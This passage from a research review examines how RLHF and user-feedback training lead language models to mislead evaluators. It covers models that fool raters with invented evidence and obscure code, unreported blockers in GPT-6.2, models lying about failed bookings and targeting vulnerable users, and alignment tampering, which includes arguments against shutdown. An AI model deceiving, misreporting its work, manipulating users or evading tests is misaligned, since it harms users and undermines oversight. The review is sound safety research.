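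When the rater's choices are enough to determine the returns, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. But someone still has to find out what those beliefs are, and they differ from person to person. Nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features they care about.

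Lang and colleagues also mention ways to reduce the rater's ignorance directly. Developers could combine many quick judgments of partial evidence with a few slower ones based on the full record. They could also let raters question the system about what it did, but this helps only if the system answers truthfully, and Lang and colleagues say that getting a model to reveal what it knows is an unsolved problem. Their theoretical model leaves out systems that write part of the evidence themselves by reporting on their own work, such as a booking assistant that claims success after a booking has failed.

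### Arguments and programs that fool people

The theory predicts that raters with limited time or information will train models to look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training models on two tasks with known correct answers and asking people to judge outputs from before and after training.

The QuALITY task consists of questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Wen and colleagues gave the model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, two possible answers to each question. It had to pick one and argue for it. They trained it separately against a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on answers with supporting arguments, and a general one, which was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

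For APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, their raters had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program. So in training, they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another, and higher than the 0.49 between the raters and the full set of tests.

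In the human study, 35 native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes per QuALITY question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice and did not know which model had produced an output. Each setting used 250 questions.

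| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, raters approved more of the model's outputs, though correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase was not merely due to the trained model failing on harder questions.

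If a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the false positive rate is the average overestimation error on wrong outputs. The trained models therefore showed what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation relative to the models they started from.

Raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the other model's. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY with both models, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two QuALITY settings and for 90% in the APPS setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is much weaker for APPS (p = 0.049) than for either QuALITY setting (p = 0.003 for each).

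On QuALITY, both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the trained models did so more convincingly. One supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. The trained models also argued more consistently, while the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed that its argument was flawed.

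On APPS, training made incorrect programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. Raters who could not follow a program relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full test set but failed the first test a rater wrote. The trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. This differs from tampering with coding tests or memorising their answers, because the raters wrote their tests after training had ended.

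Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, meaning the correct answer on QuALITY and the full test set on APPS. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This supports their explanation that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models more misleading.

The researchers then tried a possible safeguard, a probe of the model's internal activations. In earlier work, this method had scored near-perfectly at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. On the models in this experiment, it did little better than guessing.

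### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues describe their method as a standard RLHF pipeline in which misleading behaviour emerged without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, so they first ran the published code on QuALITY with the general reward model. They reproduced the main training pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly.

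But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B on 88.5% of questions. This made Chandna and colleagues suspicious, so they examined the code and found two faults in the QuALITY experiments.

The code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens before showing it to the policy, although Llama 2 can read 4,096. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. To check GPT-4o, they had it answer the questions from the full passages, and it was right on 95% of the training examples and 92% of the validation examples.

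During reinforcement learning, both reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage. They could therefore score how convincing an argument sounded, but not whether it matched the text. The task-specific reward model had not been given the passages in its own training either. The policy usually could not find the right answer, and it was trained to raise its score from reward models that could not recognise that answer.

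Chandna and colleagues fixed the set-up and trained again. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards, and gave the reward model more detailed instructions. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, the reward had risen while accuracy stayed close to 50%.

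To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers kept the newer model and the new instructions but cut the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed near chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. However, the fall in accuracy they had reproduced with the original code did not return. Either the new model or the new instructions must have prevented it, but they did not find out which. They take this as a sign that the original result is fragile.

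The APPS experiment had a milder version of the same problem. Its code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could encourage dense, unreadable code regardless of the raters. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of its effect.

The evidence from Chandna and colleagues is limited because they reran only one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model, and did no human study. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They compared the reward with accuracy, whereas the original finding was about what people approve. A policy whose accuracy stays at chance may still be learning to persuade, and the only way to find out is to show its arguments to people. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback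 creates an incentive to mislead.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had built flawed supervision into the experiment on purpose. They did not instruct the model to deceive, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. In their view, an exploitable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, since most practical rewards can be exploited. They say that withholding the story from the task-specific reward model imitates people without time to check a long source, and that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper does not mention these choices. They add that the human judges in the earlier work that Wen and colleagues cite had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

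The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. Many real evaluators never read the source, and developers need to know what training against them does. It is harder to defend making the policy pick an answer when it cannot see the relevant text. The policy cannot say that it does not know, and it has little chance to improve its accuracy, which is the main alternative to becoming more persuasive. But correctness improved in the control runs with the true reward, so if those runs used the same shortened passages, the policy could still learn to answer somewhat more accurately.

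The critique does not undermine the human result, because none of the faults affected the raters' side of the study. Although the raters could check answers against the passage, they approved many more wrong answers after training than before. Arguments that had persuaded the evaluator used in training also persuaded them. The experiment also remains a fair demonstration of the mechanism that Lang and colleagues describe, in an extreme form where the evaluator sees nothing that would distinguish a true answer from a false one.

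The QuALITY experiment does not support the claim about standard RLHF. The 24.1-point increase comes from a set-up that few developers would choose, and nobody knows how much of it would remain if the reward model and the policy could both read the passage. The rerun suggests that when a model can earn reward by answering correctly, training may mostly teach it to do so. The APPS result is less affected by these problems, but it depends on ten raters and a reward that checked only two easy tests.

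### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 did not report

More recent evidence comes from models in commercial use. OpenAI tests whether its models admit to obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's launch post of November 2026, reports that both new models failed to mention such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so this was not a general decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in its section "Blocker Deception".

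On most other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, doubts that this is reassuring. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did.

An unreported obstacle resembles the hidden error message. If a grader reads only the final report, a report that leaves out the missing file may look like finished work, and training would reward the omission. But nobody has shown that this happened. Both models also use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks than earlier ones, and a model that has learned to be brief might drop an obstacle along with other details. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This suggests that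 the models can often report an obstacle when told to, which is consistent with both explanations. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with graders who read only the final report and the other with graders who also see the full record of the work. It would then compare how often each copy leaves out an obstacle.

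## Users who can be influenced

A system can get a faulty program approved by hiding its faults, but the rater still wants a program that works. It can also raise its score by changing the rater, including what they believe, want and do next. This risk is greatest when users are the evaluators, as they partly were for the GPT-4o update, because they talk to the system before rating it and reveal a lot about themselves.

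### Corrupted rewards and changing preferences

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat a deceived or improperly influenced supervisor as one of several ways a reward can go wrong, along with software bugs and faulty sensors. In their model, every situation s has a true reward R(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the system observes:

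observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

Corruption in a reward signal does not average out over many observations as random noise would, because it depends on the situation, and the system's actions determine which situations arise. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always reports the maximum reward. A chatbot can similarly corrupt its reward by persuading a user to approve of everything.

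A system cannot detect the problem from observed rewards alone. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any true reward R, there is an opposite world where the true reward is 1 − R and the corruption reverses it, so the system observes the same numbers in both. The two true rewards add up to 1 at every step, so the better a policy does in one world, the worse it does in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about which corruptions are possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. They propose giving the system extra information, such as "decoupled" feedback, where it can learn the value of a situation without being in it. For a chatbot, this could mean asking someone outside the conversation to judge it.

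This approach assumes that a true reward exists. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), and the system's actions can change that state.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown one at −100. The first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

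−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

From three steps onwards, a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them does best by converting him.

Counting only Bob's initial preferences protects him if developers record them before he changes. If they record them afterwards, the system will keep him a conspiracy theorist, and will even convert him again if he recovers. Updating the record may not help, because the converted Bob will ask for more of the same. Counting only his final preferences is riskier. The system then gains reward from converting him within a single step, because the Bob who judges the conversion has already changed. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this last case, because annotators judge a response after it may have persuaded them.

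Training a system to plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but not others. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of problems where a person can change only once, influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if it leads to a higher average reward than any policy without it. A short horizon, however, encourages clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later.

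They also compare eight definitions of what such a system should optimise. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often rules out any action. The strictest definition allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would be at least as satisfied with it as with no action. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

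In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit such incentives. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that already had safety training. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 while playing the user. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which needs good and bad examples but not comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

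The experiment covered four kinds of task, divided into 28 sub-environments with about 128,000 opening situations.

| Task | Sub-environments | Simulated user | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal, and rates support highly | Encourages the user and leaves out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | 4 | Cannot see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | Claims success, ignores the failure or casts doubt on the trip |
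| Action advice | 8 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gives higher ratings after a good experience | Leaves out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | 4 | Reveals a political opinion and likes agreement | Agrees strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, the trained model encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to take medication from work and sell it. Before training, the model had behaved well except in some action-advice conversations. KTO training reached the harmful replies through random variation in the model's answers, without a deliberate search. Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

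Some of it carried over to other tasks. A model trained only on action advice, for instance, consistently lied about failed bookings.

Williams and colleagues also asked one therapy-talk model to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost never led the model to avoid the harmful behaviour, and usually justified the behaviour as good for the user. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

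### When two users in a hundred are vulnerable

In a real population, many people would give a therapist chatbot a low rating for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixed population. Background notes described some users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement, while the independent users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

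A policy can learn this because it chooses its response separately for each prompt. Suppose that encouragement earns 1 point more than sound advice from vulnerable users and 1 point less from everyone else. Averaged over all users, it earns 0.96 points less, so a policy that could not tell users apart would learn to avoid it. A policy that can tell them apart faces two separate reward gaps. If it starts by encouraging everyone 5% of the time, the closed-form solution with β at 0.25 gives these rates:

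| Users | Share of users | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 2% | 5% | 74% |
| Others | 98% | 5% | 0.1% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1.6% |

A developer who tracked only the average would see harmful encouragement fall by two thirds. The share of vulnerable users affects how many training examples come from them, but not which response scores highest with them.

The cue that identifies vulnerable users can be arbitrary. In follow-up experiments where half the users were vulnerable, the model learned to target people who liked red and spare people who liked blue, and learned this faster than when the notes described character. When the two groups' opening situations were identical, the model had to infer from the conversation which type of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users, but also in 20% of conversations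 with the others.

Standard tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and a test of toxic language. Training often had no effect on these scores even when every simulated user was exploitable, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the starting model's. The tests consist of quiz questions, requests for feedback on writing and sentences to complete, so they give the model no reason to treat the user as vulnerable. The researchers compare the learned behaviour, which nobody planted, to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger.

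An AI judge could spot overt harm in conversations like those used in training. But only the developer has those conversations, so an outside tester might never test the model with the kind of user it harms.

### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, using HH-RLHF and a second public preference dataset. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data. The trained models scored better on the standard tests but remained about as harmful in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

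The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, whatever rating the user gave. This is close to decoupled feedback, since GPT-4o-mini takes no part in the conversations it judges. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale, with any conversation scoring above 2 removed. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

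In the booking task, the judge had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. Filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The judge often failed to flag this, and a user would find it harder to detect than a missing ticket. The judge also missed much of the subtle encouragement in the action-advice task.

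In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the problematic conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Penalties on agreement have the same weakness.

### How much the simulation shows

Simulated users gave all the ratings in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool consistently failed, and simulated users who took a harmful action tended to have a good experience. The simulated users also rated every reply, whereas real users rarely rate replies. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. If 2% of users were vulnerable and reacted at that rate, a million messages would receive only about 20 hearts from them.

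Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does. The 2% result means that only a small minority of users has to give exploitable feedback. They consider an experiment with real users too costly and ethically difficult. They cite the study of human raters by Wen and colleagues as support, but that study is disputed, which weakens the support it provides. They also argue that users are easier to exploit than paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

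The reply is a good answer to the objection that most people would not reward harmful advice. The rarity of ratings would not protect users much either, since at the same rates a billion messages would yield about 20,000 hearts from vulnerable users. But the simulation cannot show that real vulnerable people reward harmful responses as reliably as the simulated ones did, or that their conversations identify them as clearly as a note calling them gullible. Companies also usually combine users' ratings with other rewards, as Meta did.

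Some evidence on the first point comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

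The simulation assumes this pattern, in which some harmful conversations please the people having them. The pattern does not show that Claude learned to target anyone. Users sought out many of these conversations themselves, by asking for verdicts on their partners or messages to send. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the response with more potential for harm. Replacing users' ratings with such a model would therefore not reliably remove the incentive.

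Some users may also rate in bad faith, to push a model towards harmful behaviour on purpose.

The simulated users followed the same rating instructions in every round, so even if the simulation were realistic, it would show an error growing under optimisation, not an evaluator getting worse. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" for a similar reason. They follow the distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) between exploiting a flaw in the process that produces rewards and tampering with the process itself. Tampering with users would mean changing them more deeply and for longer.

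### Whether people's judgment changes

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 participants to test whether contact with a biased AI changes people's judgments. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified new groups as more sad 65.3% of the time.

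The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias, it answered "more sad" every time. Nothing in the faces predicted the random labels, so the network was most accurate when it always gave the more common answer.

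A new group of 50 people then judged faces alongside the biased network. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change their mind. The share of "more sad" responses among their first answers rose from 49.9% at baseline to 56.3% during the interaction, reaching 61.4% in the final block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had absorbed its bias and were not merely copying it.

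Another 50 people did the same task with human answers in place of the network's. Their first answers moved from 50.6% to 51.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. The label on the answers affected people's bias as well as the content did. People became less biased when told that the network's answers came from a person, and more biased when told that human answers came from an AI.

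The first group's bias was 3.1 percentage points, and the people who worked with the network shifted by 6.4, about twice as much. If a second network learned from their answers and the ratio held, the bias would roughly double each round until it approached its maximum. In the chain of people, the final shift was 0.9 points, less than a third of the original bias, so at that ratio the bias would die out. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network, so their experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing after the first round.

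Contact with AI can also improve people's judgment. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5. The two algorithms had equally strong measured effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Raters who do not notice a biased system's influence are unlikely to correct for it.

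A third experiment, with 100 participants, used images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. When asked for a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. After briefly seeing these images, people chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. The choices of people who saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly. Glickman and Sharot do not know how long such effects last.

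A later study, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, reports that simulated generative AI amplified stereotypes in several samples of adults, in experiments that used images of white men and women. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with 616 people to test whether such warnings help. Participants classified fictional tissue samples by their predominant colour, with help from an AI that always mislabelled one type of sample.

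In the first experiment, 175 students worked with the AI and then without it. The table gives their error rates on the type of sample that the AI mislabelled.

| Information about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

After the AI was gone, students who had received no information made errors on only 3% of the mirror-image samples, which the AI had labelled correctly. Their 19% error rate on the other type looks like a bias they picked up from the AI. The two warned groups made fewer errors, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant once the AI was gone. A general warning about AI errors also reduced the bias in the second experiment. In the third, people who received the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

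These participants classified faces, dots and tissue samples, and none rated a chatbot's answers for training. The results are still a problem for correcting a reward model with fresh labels in each round, which assumes that the labeller's judgment stays the same. Some of the Claude conversations suggest that it may not. Sharma and colleagues found a small number of users who had acted on conspiracy theories the model had endorsed, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. Asking these users for new ratings would probably produce more approval, as it would with the converted Bob.

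*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, strengthen them in conversation and then learn the strengthened beliefs from new data, until a population settles on false ones. It looks for this whole loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this, but a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for, and a narrower range of concepts is not evidence of false beliefs.

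## A model that supplies its own preference data

A model can also influence its evaluator without changing the raters' preferences. Raters usually choose among answers the model wrote, and their labels do not record why they chose an answer. If the model's better answers happen to share an unrelated trait, the reward model may learn to reward that trait as well as quality, even though no rater wants it.

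Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model with such a trait and trained it with RLHF. They use "alignment tampering" for any case where the model's outputs skew the preference data so that training strengthens an unwanted behaviour. Despite the name, the model does not have to know it is being trained, and nobody has to falsify a label.

### How a trait gets credit for quality

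Consider a reward model that adds up two features of an answer, where the trait counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

r = a · quality + b · trait

Suppose that in every comparison the winner is one unit better than the loser, and only the winner has the trait. The difference in reward is then a + b. The comparisons determine this sum but not the separate values of a and b, so a reward model that scores only the trait fits them as well as one that scores only quality. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish between these two models.

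Real data also contain pairs where quality and the trait don't vary together, but these may not be enough to stop the model from rewarding the trait. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO for weighted sums like this one, assuming that reward differences stay small. Under that assumption, DPO approximately pushes every winner towards the same lead in reward. Suppose half the pairs are as before, and in the other half the winner is two units better and neither answer has the trait. Equal leads require a + b = 2a, so b equals a, and the trait earns as much reward as a unit of quality even though it never decided a comparison.

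Moya and colleagues prove that a trait generally gets some weight if it is more common in winners or correlated with quality, and that collecting more data of the same kind does not change this. The exception is when choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and depend only on quality. A small lead in quality then wins less reliably than a large one, and with enough varied data the correct weight, b = 0, fits best.

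### A model that writes better answers about AI

Hahm and colleagues chose a trait that is easy to count, use of the word "AI". They had GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of answers to prompts from HH-RLHF: accurate, safe answers that kept mentioning AI, and answers that never used the word and told the user to do harmful things without any warning. They then fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B to give both kinds equally often when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", and the harmful kind otherwise. The training only partly worked. The word appeared in 42.4% of answers to prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of answers to the rest.

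The remaining steps were the usual ones. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. In a separate check, 20 people each judged 50 prompts, picking the best and worst of four answers.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Ranked by GPT-4.1 | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
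| With "AI" | Without | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Without | With "AI" | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| With "AI" | With "AI" | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Without | Without | 55.55% | 58.41% |

About 19% of the model's answers contained the word "AI", but 44% of the preferred answers did. The skew came from the quality of those answers rather than the word itself. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Sampling made the skew larger, because roughly half of all sets of four would include at least one answer with the word, and GPT-4.1 usually chose that answer.

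A reward model trained on these pairs learned the preference. On 1,000 new pairs written to differ only in the word "AI", it scored the version with the word higher 76.9% of the time. Hahm and colleagues then trained the policy with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The share of answers with "AI" rose from 0.19 to 1.00 under both methods. Best-of-16 raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. The answers also won more often against those of the starting model, so a developer who tracked only quality would have seen steady improvement.

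The same method also made nine less benign traits more common under best-of-n, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and arguments against switching the AI off.

### Isolating the cause

Hahm and colleagues built two more models to vary the link between trait and quality. In the first, answers with "AI" were only slightly better than the others. Best-of-16 still tripled their share, from 11.0% to 33.2%, and one-sided pairs favoured the word by 22.56% to 0.66%. In the second, the two kinds of answer were about equally good. One-sided pairs went against the word slightly more often (9.21%) than for it (5.74%), and its share did not rise.

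Amplification did not require the trigger phrase. It was even stronger in a version that gave both kinds of answer to all prompts. The last column of the table gives the share that would result if an answer with "AI" always beat one without it, assuming the same starting rate for every prompt.

| Answers sampled | Observed share with "AI" | Share if "AI" always won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
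| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 99.99% |

Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that had never seen the tainted pairs. On pairs that differed only in the word, all four preferred the version without it about 70 to 87% of the time. But best-of-n with any of them made the word more common, because the model's good answers contained it. Skywork-Reward, one of the four, gave matched answers an average score of 3.18 with the word and 7.70 without it, but gave the model's own answers −6.34 with the word and −37.4 without it. This matches the prediction of Shapira and colleagues' covariance condition that a trait spreads if answers with it score higher, for whatever reason.

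On matched pairs, the word raised the tainted reward model's average score by about 0.6 points, but among the model's own answers, those with the word scored about 8.5 points higher than those without it. Most of that advantage must therefore have come from quality.

To measure the effect of the tainted reward alone, the researchers prepared two clean models, in which better answers had no link to the word "AI", by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on 10,000 examples from UltraChat, a public set of chat conversations. They then trained reward models on the tainted pairs and used them to train the clean models with PPO. At the checkpoint with the best win rate, the share of answers containing "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Tainted data can therefore pass a trait on to a model that never had the link, though the effect was far weaker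 than in the main experiment. Some of the increase could come from more disclaimers, because the count includes answers with phrases like "As an AI".

Very little tainted data may be enough to cause amplification. Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the winner mentioned AI into the original HH-RLHF comparisons, at rates of 0%, 3% and 5%. At 5%, best-of-n amplified the word "AI" about as much as it did with the fully tainted data. A likely reason is that pairs where neither answer mentions AI carry no information about the word, so the few pairs that mention it can determine its weight.

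### Five rounds of fresh comparisons

Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds of labelling reduce overoptimisation when a sound labeller marks down answers that exploit the reward model. Hahm and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds would also remove a bundled trait. After each round, they took the best model so far, collected comparisons of its answers to 2,560 new prompts and added these to the existing comparisons. They then trained a new reward model on all of them and restarted training from the original policy.

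The word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, but answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth.

| Pairs in the pool | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer has "AI" | 41.21% | 22.48% | 16.88% |
| Only the rejected answer has "AI" | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
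| Both have it | 3.12% | 49.69% | 64.52% |

The best model from each round used the word in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had it on both sides and gave the reward model no information about it. Hahm and colleagues attribute the late improvement to the falling share of pairs with the word in only one answer. But that share fell because four rounds of new labels enlarged the pool. Multiplying the shares by the pool size shows that the number of pairs favouring the word grew from about 2,110 to 2,590, while the number against it stayed at about six.

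Dilution may not explain everything. One-sided pairs still made up 17% in the fifth round, and a 5% share was enough to amplify the word in the mixture test. The two tests used different optimisation methods, so they do not contradict each other. The slower gains in quality could also mean that the last reward model had become less reliable in general.

The first round changed the data for later rounds, but the change eventually slowed the word's growth, so this result does not show a self-reinforcing error. The change also removed the variety needed to correct the error, since raters cannot choose a good answer without the word if the model no longer writes any.

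### Robust reward models and a detector

Hahm and colleagues also tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. None of them separated the word from quality.

| Reward model | Preferred "AI" in matched pairs | Highest share with "AI" under PPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 96.8% | 1.00 | above 0.9 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.59 | 0.64 |

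WARM averages the weights of several reward models trained with different settings. Averaging can cancel errors that differ from model to model, but here every model was trained on the same skewed pairs. InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict the label, but the word "AI" predicted the label very well. InfoRM scored answers containing the word higher more often than the ordinary reward model did, so the policy's lower share of "AI" answers probably reflects slower learning overall.

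RRM comes closest to addressing the cause. It adds comparisons with answers taken from other prompts, so that traits unrelated to the prompt appear more evenly among winners and losers. This reduced the skew but did not remove it. In the enlarged data, the word appeared only in the winner in 10.32% of pairs and only in the loser in 4.11%. With all three reward models, best-of-n increased both quality and the frequency of the word.

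Some of this trade-off is built into the experiment. The starting model's good answers nearly all mention AI, so anything that suppresses the word also suppresses the good answers. A model that already wrote some good answers without the word could more easily stop using it and still answer well.

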